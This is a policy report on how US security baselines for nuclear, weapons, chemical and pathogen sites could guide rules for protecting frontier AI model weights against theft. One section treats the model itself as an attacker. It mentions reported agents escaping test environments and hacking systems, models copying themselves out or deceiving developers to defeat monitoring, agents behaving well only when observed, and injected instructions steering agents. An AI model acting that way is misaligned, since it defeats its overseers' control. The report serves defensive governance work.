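# Security Rules for Weapons Sites, Defense Contractors, Chemical Plants and Pathogen Laboratories as Models for AI Developers

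## What a security baseline is and what an AI developer has to protect

A security baseline is the minimum protection a government requires of a private organization that holds something dangerous or secret. The United States has written baselines for companies that make its weapons, plants with large stocks of toxic chemicals, laboratories that work with deadly pathogens, and sites that hold nuclear material. Each one combines a description of the attacker, called the adversary baseline, with a set of duties for the operator, the organization that holds the asset and must protect it.

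The companies that train frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, hold an asset that may belong on that list. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, examined seven American security regimes for the research organization RAND and found that they shared a belief that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. Whether the same holds for AI developers is disputed. Some have made voluntary commitments, but competition weakens their incentive to keep them. Heavy rules, however, could shut out small firms. A drafter who thinks rules are justified still has to know what the asset is and whom to guard it against.

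### Model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A thief avoids the cost of training and pays only to run it. RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

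Nobody can recall stolen model weights. A bank can cancel a stolen card number, and police can recover stolen plutonium, but a thief can copy weights at will and run them on any sufficiently large set of chips. The developer can't monitor that use, because its monitoring runs only on its own servers. By 2024, RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly. It cited a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024.

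Weights are the easiest of a developer's secrets to protect, but they are not the only one. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a defender has some chance of noticing when someone copies them out. The architecture, meaning the structure of the model before training begins, is small enough for an engineer to memorize. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) treat this kind of know-how as a separate asset, spread over code, documents and conversations. It is valuable because better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They accept that a developer might reasonably protect its weights to a high level and its know-how to a much lower one. A baseline for weights therefore leaves the know-how partly exposed, and a thief who gets the weights can work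 out some of the know-how from them.

Developers can't keep a model file locked in a vault, because they need to use it. They train models, run experiments on them, use them inside the company, serve them to the public over the internet and sometimes install them on a customer's premises. RAND considered all five settings, and each gives attackers different ways to reach the file.

A baseline also has to specify whether it covers theft or sabotage. A thief copies the model and leaves the original running, so an inventory would show nothing missing. A saboteur changes or destroys the original, for example by corrupting the training data, planting hidden behavior in the weights or wiping them. The defenses overlap only partly. A hardware limit on how fast data can leave a server will slow a thief who needs terabytes, but it won't stop an insider from altering a few lines of training code. RAND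 limited its study to theft and set aside the integrity and availability of models, so a developer could meet its highest level and still have weak protection against tampering.

### The design basis threat

A design basis threat is a baseline description of the adversary that lists the attackers' numbers, skills, tools and inside help. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, has kept one in its regulations since 1979. The version in force in July 2026, published in the online federal code as eCFR's *Purpose and scope*, has separate lists for sabotage and for theft of bomb material, in nearly the same words. Both lists describe well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or be killed, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and may strike as one group or several. The attackers may also have truck bombs, boat bombs, a knowledgeable accomplice on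 the staff and the means for a cyber attack. More specific details, such as particular weapons and ammunition, are in restricted documents open only to cleared people with a need to know.

NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) limits the list to the largest adversary that a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defend against, given that such guards generally have only the weapons open to civilians. An older rule, section 50.13 of the nuclear regulations, excludes certain attackers because of who they are. Under NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), an operator need not take measures specifically against attack or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The commission adopted this rule amid fears that Cuba might strike reactors in Florida. It has since insisted that the two limits are different,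 because the design basis threat depends on what attackers can do, whoever sent them.

If Section 50.13 applied to AI, developers would not have to defend against states, the thieves best equipped to rob them. States are also the most likely thieves of a frontier model because they have strategic reasons to want one, the means to run it and a standing corps of hackers. RAND cites testimony in which the FBI's director implied that China alone has more than 175,000. The exemption made sense in its original setting because the armed forces are responsible for repelling a foreign military. But an intruder stealing a file may enter through a supplier's software and go unnoticed for years, and the operator is usually best placed to detect the intrusion. The operator also cannot identify intruders' nationality while the break-in is under way.

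A baseline for model weights would do better to follow the design basis threat and describe an attacker's capabilities. It would then reach the limit of what a private operator can defend against, because a company may be no more able to stop a top intelligence service than a plant's guards are to stop an army.

### RAND's five security levels

Which attackers a company can defend against is partly a technical question, and RAND has developed a scale for it. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, listed 38 ways of stealing model weights, from password guessing to armed break-in, and asked experts how feasible each method was for each class. It used the results to define Security Levels 1 to 5 (SL1 to SL5). Each level contains the measures a developer would need against the matching class of attacker, plus everything in the levels below.

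| Level | Attacker the level should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, basic encryption of weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, a watch on every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Insider threat program, interfaces that resist copying, two independent layers of security |
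| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, hardware that protects weights during use, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation outside production use, eight layers |

Moving from SL3 to SL4 means defending against governments as well as criminals. Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably infeasible for any attacker covered by SL3 but feasible for at least one covered by the higher levels. The main concern at SL4 is the advanced persistent threat (APT), a skilled, well-funded and patient attacker, usually a state, that keeps a foothold in a network. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, the work might take around five years, and a company would probably need help from the national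 security agencies.

The security levels are less exact toward the top. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether weights can be secure without reducing the number of people with access to the low tens. Some thought this was essential, and others thought it unnecessary or unworkable. RAND warns that its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

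RAND's security levels borrow from government rules. SL3 includes the federal requirements for sensitive but unclassified information on contractors' computers, and SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that of top secret intelligence. A regulator who adopted RAND's levels would also be adopting parts of these older regimes, along with any strengths and faults they have.

### Where developers place themselves

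Developers tend to describe themselves using their own scales. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, surveyed twelve published company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and eleven include measures to secure model weights. The triggers for these measures vary by company. OpenAI uses "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds, while Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels". California law now requires large developers to publish thresholds of this sort.

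Anthropic restated its position most fully in 2026, when it announced a third version of its voluntary policy in February (Anthropic 2026) and put *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) into effect on July 8. According to the commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the February version keeps the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a step on the company's own scale, for all its models. The policy also requires security to cover insiders, and its recommendations for the industry refer to SL4. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic now argues that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since a developer that bound itself alone might fall behind.

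None of these statements puts a company at a definite level on RAND's scale. SL3 is the nearest match for Anthropic's description because it is the first level to include insiders, but similar wording doesn't verify that the company meets it. SL4 appears as a goal for everyone, not as a level that a company claims to have reached. The other companies' thresholds grade how dangerous a model is, whereas RAND's levels grade security by which attackers would fail to steal the model. A drafter who wants to know a company's security level will have to send someone to inspect its security.

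### Three kinds of standard

Once the attacker is defined, a rule can set requirements for the operator in several ways. The reactor security rules that NRC (2026) proposed in June to rewrite contain an example of each.

A prescriptive standard specifies the security measure itself. For example, existing rules require a reactor site to have at least ten armed responders. A performance standard specifies the result and lets the operator choose how to achieve it. Instead of requiring a set level of lighting, the proposal would require a plant to detect and assess intruders at all times, using any technology that works. A risk-informed standard scales the requirement to the danger. The present rule requires an operator to review its security program every 24 months, while the proposal would base the frequency of reviews on their importance to plant safety.

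A prescriptive rule for protecting model weights might require hardware keys for every login. A performance rule might require that no single employee be able to copy the weights out unnoticed. A risk-informed rule might make both requirements stricter as models grow more capable.

The commission wants to move from the first kind toward the other two. Its chairman, Ho K. Nieh, argued in the announcement (NRC, 2026) that the old rules reflect "the threats and technologies of the past". Modern sensors can outperform a guard in dim light. The agency estimates that the industry would save a net $557 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group, thinks saving money is the only purpose of the changes. In UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes*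 (2026), he argues that the new rules would accept terrorist attacks with worse results than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and he calls this "the height of irresponsibility". He also objects to letting owners replace their own armed responders with local police, who have other duties and less training for such an attack. The NRC would have to approve any plan that relied on outside responders alone.

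The proposal was still not final in late October. At that time, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a licensing rule as the first major reactor change completed under the same presidential order.

Much of this dispute is about testing. An inspector can check a requirement for ten guards by counting them, but has to see any other arrangement tried to find out whether it would defeat the attackers. The proposal is therefore open to criticism for allowing more freedom in the choice of defenses while requiring less frequent trials. It would keep the design basis threat as the standard and at least one full mock attack a year, but it would cut tactical drills from four a year to two and have each guard join a mock attack once every three years instead of annually.

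An AI regulator would face the same trade-off in a field where attack methods change faster. RAND warns that a developer may follow a loose framework faithfully and remain insecure, or may complete a rigid checklist and neglect weaknesses specific to its own systems. For a government-enforced regime, Mitch and colleagues suggest combining all three kinds of standard and adding inspections and government teams that try to break in. That seems the sounder approach, provided the government can find people skilled enough to staff those teams.

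### An invented developer, and four questions

Rules like these are hard to judge in the abstract, so it helps to apply all of them to one invented company. It has 3,000 staff, of whom 200 can access the model weights, and 60 of those 200 are foreign nationals. It leases two data centers, has one office where its researchers work, and holds one defense contract.

Each of these facts complicates security. Two hundred people is only one employee in fifteen, but some of RAND's experts would permit only the low tens. The 60 foreign nationals matter wherever access depends on citizenship. Because the data centers are leased, another company owns the buildings and may control who enters them. The office holds the know-how, on screens and in conversation, even if no copy of the weights ever enters it. The defense contract may already place part of the company under federal security rules written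 for quite different secrets.

Four questions make the regimes comparable: who names the adversary, whom the rules cover, who chooses the measures, and who checks and pays. Mitch and colleagues instead divide a regime into leadership, requirements, verification and enforcement, and treat the attacker as part of the requirements. For model weights, the attacker deserves a separate question because aiming for SL5 rather than SL3 changes nearly everything else a developer would have to do.

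Nuclear power offers a full set of answers. The NRC describes the adversary in its design basis threat, in outline to the public and in detail to cleared readers. The design basis threat covers power reactors and the fuel plants that hold weapons-usable material. The NRC and the operator share the choice of measures, and the 2026 proposal would shift more of that choice to the operator. The NRC approves each plant's security plan and inspects the result, while the operator pays for the guards and fences. As the NRC acknowledged in 2007, the law forbids it to weigh economic factors when it decides how much protection is adequate, and lets it consider them only when it decides how operators are to comply.

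## How each regime says whom the operator must keep out

Few other American regimes describe an adversary as plainly as the NRC does. The rules for weapons sites list the attacker's capabilities, and the Pentagon's top level of computer security specifies a class of attacker. In the remaining regimes, a reader has to infer the attacker from a secrecy marking, a scenario or the operator's own assessment. The arrangement for AI developers is even looser, because they either name their own adversary or don't name one at all.

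To compare these forms, suppose a foreign intelligence service has recruited one of the 200 employees who can access the hypothetical developer's weights. The service has hacking tools and patience, and the employee gives it a valid login and knowledge of the alarms. Because the attacker is a state, the developer would need at least SL4 on RAND's scale.

### Attackers the government describes

The Department of Energy, which owns the nuclear weapons laboratories and plants, has its own design basis threat. Unlike the NRC, it does not publish an outline of its list. The department's *Design Basis Threat (DBT)* (2016) has a secret version, closed to foreign nationals, and a restricted unclassified version. Neither is on the department's public directives site.

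The public can't read the list, but other documents show that sites must design their protection against the particular opponent it describes. The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (1994), an archived order, directed that the threat policy "shall be utilized in the design and implementation of protection programs". A later order, *Physical Protection Program*, required a site that wanted an exemption to support its request with a vulnerability or risk assessment, or with another analysis that the responsible office approved. Department slides on a 2020 revision mention the adversary's goals, a drone scenario and programs against insiders.

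The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a three-level check of contractors' computer security, instead describes the adversary by its abilities. Level 3, the highest, is meant for information that an advanced persistent threat might target. The federal code (eCFR, *Acronyms and definitions*) defines this threat as "an adversary that possesses sophisticated levels of expertise and significant resources". Such an adversary combines cyber, physical and deceptive means and adapts to the defense. The definition mentions no country, but *Updates to NIST Cybersecurity Guidance May Impact Government Contractors* (2025), from the law firm Wiley, associates these attackers with states such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

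A contractor at Level 3 has to meet a selection of requirements that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote with this attacker in mind. An assessor checks whether the contractor meets them, and the contractor does not have to show that the attacker would fail. The definition of the attacker explains why the requirements are strict.

### Attackers the reader has to infer

The rules for classified information base protection on how sensitive the information is, without specifying who might try to steal it. Under Executive Order 13526, officials mark information top secret if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security. A company with a facility clearance follows the rules for the level of secrets it holds, and the most sensitive intelligence must stay in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF),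 a specially accredited room or building. Readers can infer the likely attacker from some of the rules, such as limits on foreign ownership, which would make little sense unless the government feared foreign states.

A drafter who borrowed this form would have to decide how much harm the theft of a model would do, and would also adopt the old rules' assumption that the attacker mostly wants to read or copy documents. The thief of a frontier model wants terabytes of weights, which the developer must keep constantly in use on machines in someone else's building. The rules may therefore give the weights the right secrecy label but require the wrong measures to protect them.

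Chemical plants had security rules built around attack scenarios until Congress let the program's authority lapse in July 2023. The Department of Homeland Security sorted plants into tiers based partly on the harm attackers could cause by releasing a chemical on site or stealing it for use elsewhere. Under part 27 of title 6 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a plant's vulnerability assessment had to consider outsiders, insiders, and outsiders with inside help, a category that fits the recruited employee and his handlers well. But a scenario can describe an attack and its consequences without specifying how skilled the attackers are.

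Pathogen laboratories write their own threat assessments. Under eCFR's *Security*, a laboratory that holds select agents (the pathogens and toxins on the US control list) must have a security plan "designed according to a site-specific risk assessment" that provides "graded protection". The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Plan Guidance* suggests identifying possible attackers by asking the police and other experts, studying past crimes and terrorist attacks, or having experts model the threat, often with a design basis threat. The laboratory's leaders then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

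Laboratories get more guidance on insiders. For Tier 1 agents, those with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* gives examples of the employees to worry about. One is an infiltrator who poses as a researcher. Another is a genuine employee whom outsiders coerce or manipulate into giving them access, which is close to the case here. It also mentions people who turn to misuse after a significant change in their lives.

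Copying one part of the laboratory guidance into AI rules would do harm. Under that guidance, a laboratory generally need not consider how a thief might make a pathogen more virulent unless there is enough data to project the thief's ability to do so. A thief who has a model's weights can train the model further and remove its refusals of dangerous requests. An AI developer should therefore consider how a thief could modify the model when assessing it.

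These forms can also apply to one site at the same time. The Energy Department drew on its own threat list, the chemical rule and the select agent rule for its physical protection order (Golden 2023, *Physical Protection (DOE O 473.1A)*). On a smaller scale, the invented developer could have to protect the files under its defense contract against the attacker the Pentagon specifies, while a different attacker, or none, is specified for its weights.

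### Attackers the developer names

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to protect their most capable general-purpose models, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out one way to comply. A company that signs the code must define a "Security Goal" stating which attackers its defenses are meant to stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and "other expected threat actors". The goal must also take account of its models' current and expected capabilities.

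That measure doesn't name states. A developer could hardly deny that it expects them, but it would make that judgment itself. The measure also lists insiders and outsiders separately and doesn't mention collusion between them. A company might prepare for a hacker and for a disgruntled engineer without considering a hacker who has an engineer's help.

The code does set minimum security measures for meeting the goal. Its appendix, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, includes encryption of stored weights, a register of every copy, background checks on people who might gain access, and periodic tests of staff integrity. A company may substitute other measures if they achieve the same objectives. It may also phase in the required security as its models become more capable. The security commitment does not cover models less capable than one already free to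 download.

Signing is optional. A company may show in other ways that it complies with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Enforcement by the European Commission began on August 2, 2026, and can include requests for information, access to models and recalls.

American state law requires less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must publish a framework and comply with it, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA's database of AI laws. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's approach to securing unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal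 or external parties". Unlike RAND's levels, that phrase covers sabotage as well as theft. But it covers every possible attacker, from an amateur to a foreign intelligence service, so it doesn't indicate how strong the defense must be.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same words about weights. The main difference is that the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, another Wiley alert, reports that the governor signed this amended version on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so only California's duties are in force in December 2026.

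Neither state requires a developer to name the attackers it must keep out. Their incident-reporting rules don't fill this gap, because both laws count the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If the recruited employee copied the invented developer's model and nobody was killed or injured, the theft alone would not trigger California's 15-day deadline or New York's 72-hour one. An earlier New York State Senate text was broader, counting theft or "escape of the model weights" whenever the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

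### The same attacker in seven forms

The table shows how each kind of rule might describe the attacker to the invented developer. The wording is invented, but it follows the style of the actual rules.

| Form | Regime | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| List of capabilities | Weapons sites | A foreign service with custom hacking tools and years to spend, helped by one employee who has a valid login and knows the alarms |
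| Named class | CMMC Level 3 | Advanced persistent threats, against which the company must install the following controls |
| Secrecy level | Facility clearances and SCIFs | The weights are top secret |
| Scenario | Chemical plants | An employee copies the weights for a foreign service, and the resulting harm decides the company's tier |
| Site's own assessment | Select agents | We think a foreign service might recruit one of our 200 people with access, and we accept the following remaining risks |
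| Security goal | EU code | We aim to stop a foreign service that has recruited one of our employees |
| Published framework | California and New York | We protect unreleased weights from anyone, inside or outside, who has no permission to copy or change them |

Several of these statements leave out the employee. A secrecy level doesn't mention him, and the Pentagon's definition covers him only if recruiting him counts as "deception". The EU version looks as good as the weapons site version only because the invented developer chose to write it that way. The developer could have listed only criminals and lone insiders.

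### Whether an inspector could fail the company

An inspector who has a list of the attacker's capabilities can test the company by staging a theft. A government team plays the foreign intelligence service and, with the help of one employee, tries to get a dummy file of the right size out of the data center. If the team succeeds unnoticed, the company fails the test, and it can't easily argue that the attacker was unrealistic, because the government chose the attacker.

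A CMMC assessor examines whether each control is in place, works as intended and produces the desired result. A company whose controls all meet this test passes, even if a more capable attacker could get around them all. Similarly, inspectors of classified facilities can find an uncleared visitor or a badly built wall without considering who might exploit it.

An inspector has less basis for objecting when the operator wrote the threat assessment. The Federal Select Agent Program guidance allows any method that accurately relates threat, vulnerability and consequence. An inspector can fault a missing or careless assessment, but if the only objection is that the laboratory assumed too weak an attacker, the laboratory can dispute it. The regulation gives the inspector some further basis, because it separately requires a plan sufficient to prevent theft.

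The EU code has the same weakness, though its reporting rules make it easier to see. A company must tell the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, what its goal is, how its measures meet that goal and how far they match outside guidance such as RAND's report. Officials can therefore compare the company's goal with its measures and with rivals' goals. They would find it harder to reject a modest goal that the company has met. Their best argument would be that the code also requires the risk from theft to be acceptable, though the company sets the criteria for acceptable risk too.

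California could act against a company that broke its own framework or lied about following it, but it could not easily object to a framework that promised little. The California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft said that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans". A cautious lawyer might well advise the invented developer to leave the foreign service out, since each attacker named in the framework adds a commitment the developer could fail to meet.

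### Whether the description keeps up

Lists of threats go out of date, and operators tend not to prepare for a new threat until the list includes it. According to Oak Ridge Today, the Energy Department's inspector general found that security contractors would generally train and test against drones only if the department's guidance identified them as a means of attack. In September 2020, nearly four years after approving the order, the department approved the change that added a drone scenario. For an AI developer, four years would span several generations of models and hacking tools.

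A named class lasts longer because it contains so little detail. The Pentagon's definition of an advanced persistent threat comes from a NIST text of March 2011 and still describes the attacker well, but the controls have aged faster. In August 2026, Level 3 still used requirements from February 2021, although NIST had drafted a revision that, in its latest round alone, added fourteen controls on matters such as supply chains and network separation. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) commits the Pentagon to updating the program as threats evolve, but each update requires a formal rulemaking.

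Operators can revise their own assessments much faster. The guidance for pathogen laboratories calls for a review at least yearly, or when the threat changes, and both state laws require developers to review their frameworks every year. The EU code generally requires an updated report on a company's most capable models at least every six months. But an operator can complete these reviews without learning anything new. A laboratory or an AI company knows its own systems better than any official does, but it sees little of what foreign intelligence services are planning, so it could repeat the same mistake in each review.

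### Whether the government can publish it

A public rule can include a class of attacker or a secrecy level without helping anyone break in. Publishing a detailed list of attacker capabilities is riskier, because a thief could learn from it what the defense does not expect. The Energy Department therefore restricts the whole document. That would be awkward for the hypothetical developer, because 60 of the 200 people with access to its weights are foreign nationals, who could not read the secret version. Some of them may be the engineers who would have to build the defenses.

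A laboratory's assessment is even less suitable for publication, because under the guidance it should record which risks the laboratory has left unmitigated and why. Under the EU code, companies send the comparable material to the AI Office, unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise. California and New York require companies to publish the framework but let them redact passages to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. A developer that wrote "we cannot yet stop a foreign service" would have good reason to redact that sentence, even though it is the one the public most needs to see.

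The NRC's compromise suits model weights better than any of these. A government could publish a short outline requiring developers to withstand a state intelligence service with an accomplice on the staff, and keep the details of the attacker's tools and tactics in a restricted annex. The annex would need to be revised on a fixed schedule, perhaps every year, and to have a version that engineers without clearances could use. Developers would add what they know about their own systems, but they could not choose to plan for a weaker attacker.

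### When the model is the attacker

None of the older regimes had to account for an asset that might try to leave by itself. A virus can escape through a torn glove, but an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision, can look for a password. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases of AI agents getting out of test environments and hacking other systems.

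The older definitions differ in whether they could cover an AI model. The laboratory guidance defines a threat as "a person or organizations", which excludes a model. The Pentagon defines an advanced persistent threat as "an adversary" with expertise and resources, which as written could arguably include a capable agent. The controls fit an agent less well, because NIST wrote them to keep intruders out of a contractor's network, whereas an AI developer puts the agent inside its own network and gives it work to do.

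The newer rules cover threats from the model itself. The EU code's list of insider threats includes models that copy themselves out of the developer's systems or carry out sabotage, and its remedies include running models in isolated software environments and checking training data for signs of tampering. California and New York require large developers to describe how they manage the risk that a model used inside the company will get around human oversight. Both also count a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident if the model did it to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and outside any test designed to bring out that behavior. An agent that left a test environment without deceiving anyone might meet none of these conditions.

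The widest definition is in S. 4656, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Gillibrand introduced on June 2, 2026. Its definition of a "covered incident" includes any case in which a model "autonomously attempts to exfiltrate such model weights" or to gain unauthorized access to systems that contain them. An attempt counts even if nobody is hurt, and there is no exception for tests. The definition also covers attempts by foreign adversaries to get sensitive information through "compromised personnel".

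A contractor would have to report either kind of attempt to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering it. If an agent broke into systems that held no weights, the contractor would more likely report it under a separate heading for worrying behavior, which includes "unauthorized autonomous action" and allows seven days. The bill would bind only companies that develop or provide a model for the Pentagon under contract, and only if the Secretary of Defense had designated the model as significant for national security. It would require those companies to report attempts, but not to be able to stop an attacker.

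A baseline could include the model as an attacker in one sentence. It would require the invented developer to contain an agent that runs on the company's most capable model, has every permission such agents receive in ordinary work, and is trying to copy the weights out. An inspector could fail the company on that requirement, because the company already has the attacker and can run the test itself under supervision. The requirement would also stay current, since each new model would replace the last as the attacker, and publishing it would not help a thief.

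The trial should test whether the barriers hold when someone instructs the agent to break out. Observing only whether the agent tries to break out on its own would prove less, because an agent that behaves well under observation may behave differently elsewhere.

A foreign intelligence service might also act through an AI agent. An outsider who slips instructions to an agent with access to the weights creates the same risk that the laboratory guidance describes for a manipulated employee, without recruiting anyone. The hypothetical developer should therefore count its agents as well as its 200 people when it works out who can reach its weights.

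## Energy Department weapons sites and the 2012 Y-12 break-in

By the early 1980s, the Energy Department had a design basis threat for its weapons sites, which is a detailed description of the attacker they must defend against. Those sites therefore offer a long record of how well this approach works. The department also spent heavily and matched each site's defenses to the danger of what the site held. Even so, on July 28, 2012, three antiwar activists cut through the fences at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee and reached the wall of a building that stores highly enriched uranium.

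### How protection rises with the asset

Contractors run and guard the weapons sites for the Energy Department. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semiautonomous agency inside the department, oversees seven of the sites, including Y-12.

The Department of Energy starts its grading with the nuclear material. An order approved on August 5, 2026, sorts this material into four categories by quantity and by how close it is to being usable in a bomb. An assembled weapon is always in Category I, the highest. Uranium-235 reaches Category I at five kilograms if it is pure metal and at 20 kilograms if it is in an oxide, but no amount of low-grade material qualifies. For plutonium, the thresholds are two kilograms for pure metal and six for an oxide.

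To guard against piecemeal theft, the order also requires a site to consider whether an attacker could gather several small stocks in one place and complete the theft from there. If so, the stocks may count together as a higher category. The same rule would suit model weights, which a developer may store in pieces on many servers.

A higher category brings a stronger defense. According to *Nuclear Security* (2004), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the most sensitive sites had alarms, barriers, checkpoints, hardened vaults and a heavily armed guard force, and they allowed nobody to be alone with bomb material. The guards' goal depended on what attackers were likely to want. If attackers might build and set off a crude bomb on the spot, the guards might have to stop them before they touched the material ("denial of access").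 If attackers wanted to steal a finished weapon, the guards had to stop them before they completed the theft ("denial of task"). If they wanted to steal material, the guards had to keep them from leaving and take it back ("containment with recapture").

Recapture doesn't protect model weights once a copy is outside, so denial of task suits them better. A developer could accept that an intruder might open the file, as long as the company could stop him before he copied terabytes out of the building.

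The Energy Department mostly uses performance standards. GAO's *Homeland Defense* (2009) compared this approach with the Pentagon's rules for nuclear weapons in its custody. The Pentagon required a chain-link fence seven feet high, while the Energy Department accepted a wall, a fence or any other barrier that met its performance standard. Prescriptive rules could be expensive. The Navy read one Pentagon standard as requiring it to build a weapons storage facility underground, so it did not compare the cost of any alternative.

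In 2004 the Energy Department's sites tested their defenses with computer models, expert reviews and mock attacks. Each site recorded the results in a secret plan that also stated how much risk the department would accept. Contractors assessed themselves, federal field offices surveyed them every year, and a separate office inspected the sites with the most dangerous material about every 18 months.

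### How the attacker list changed

The list in force on September 11, 2001, dated from 1999. Department officials saw almost immediately that it was obsolete, but replacing it took 21 months. GAO attributed the delay to two causes. First, the intelligence agencies' estimate of the terrorist threat, on which the department normally based its list, came out nine months late after sharp arguments over how many attackers to expect and what it would cost to stop them. Second, the department then sought agreement among its offices and contractors, typically allowing 60 days for comments on a draft and another 60 to settle disputes.

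In the meantime, sites officially had to withstand only the attackers on the 1999 list. They had gone on higher alert, which cost each site an unplanned $18,000 to nearly $200,000 a week, mostly for overtime that left guards tired and short of training. The Secretary of Energy also ordered every site to plan for denial, but the sites disagreed about what denial meant. Some estimated that full compliance would cost $30 million to $200 million, and they never finished the work.

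The May 2003 list assumed a larger group of terrorists than the old one, but for most sites the group was still smaller than in the intelligence estimate. Sites that handled complete weapons had to plan for a force near the low end of the estimate, and the other Category I sites had to plan for about as many attackers as in the early 1980s. The department's security officials argued that the estimate described the worst case anywhere in the world over ten years, while they wanted the largest threat that sites inside the United States could credibly face over five. GAO pointed out that the 2003 estimate did not distinguish between threats at home and abroad. Officials at all levels of the department told GAO that money had played a large role, and some called the result the "funding basis threat".

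Some officials also objected to assuming weaker attackers at sites with lower-graded assets. At a few sites without finished weapons, terrorists might have been able to assemble and set off a crude nuclear bomb. The department's inspection office thought these sites should plan for as many attackers as the weapons sites, since the worst outcome at both was a nuclear explosion. A regulator who assumed weaker thieves for less capable AI models would face the same objection if a less capable model could do as much harm.

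The department set a deadline of late 2006 for meeting the stricter list, but some sites expected to need up to five years. GAO concluded that they would probably be at higher risk in the meantime, judged against the attackers on the new list. One site had planned to begin work with nuclear material in 2003 under security plans that did not meet even the 1999 list, but it postponed the work after inspectors objected.

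The department then began issuing its lists faster. According to a follow-up note to GAO's *Nuclear Security*, it decided that its usual procedure did not suit the times, and the Deputy Secretary issued new lists directly in 2004 and 2005. DOE's *Design Basis Threat Policy (U)* (2004) lasted less than 14 months, and the sites could not build that fast. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, obtained two reports on the sites' progress. According to POGO, fewer than half of eleven sites would be ready by the 2008 deadline.

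DOE's *Graded Security Protection (GSP) Policy* (2008) dropped the name "design basis threat" and lowered the requirement. POGO's *Transforming US Strategic Posture and Weapons Complex* (2009) counted it as the fourth new requirement in six years. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2010) found the new policy "conceptually identical" to the old ones, except that it generally assumed a smaller and less capable group of terrorists than the 2005 requirement had. Most sites stopped working toward the 2005 requirement.

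The policy is secret, so outsiders had to guess at the reasons for it. The trade journalist George Lobsenz wrote that it seemed designed to allow weaker protection at some sites if the department judged the terrorist threat less severe than before. Cost is another plausible reason, since annual spending on guards and physical security had risen almost 60 percent after inflation between 2001 and 2008, to $862 million.

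### The orders in force now

The Department of Energy's *Design Basis Threat (DBT) Order* (2016) replaced the 2008 policy and brought back the old name. It remains in force as Order 470.3C, Change 2, updated in February 2024.

The department has since rewritten most of the related rules. Order 470.7, issued in August 2026, replaced eight others, including those on physical protection, guard forces and nuclear material accounting. The order is part of a wider campaign that revised or canceled about 58 directives in its first phase, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026).

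Under the new order, NNSA sites still start from the secret attacker list. The rest of the department adapts its defenses to each site, using threat findings that a designated federal official has approved, and must specify the attackers' numbers, equipment and tactics. Facilities covered by an order from DOE's Office of Nuclear Energy follow that order instead of the secret list.

Such changes take effect one contract at a time, because a contractor's old duties remain in force until someone amends its contract. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I*, which lists the orders that apply to the physics laboratory, added Order 470.7 on August 18, 2026, but still includes the 2016 attacker list.

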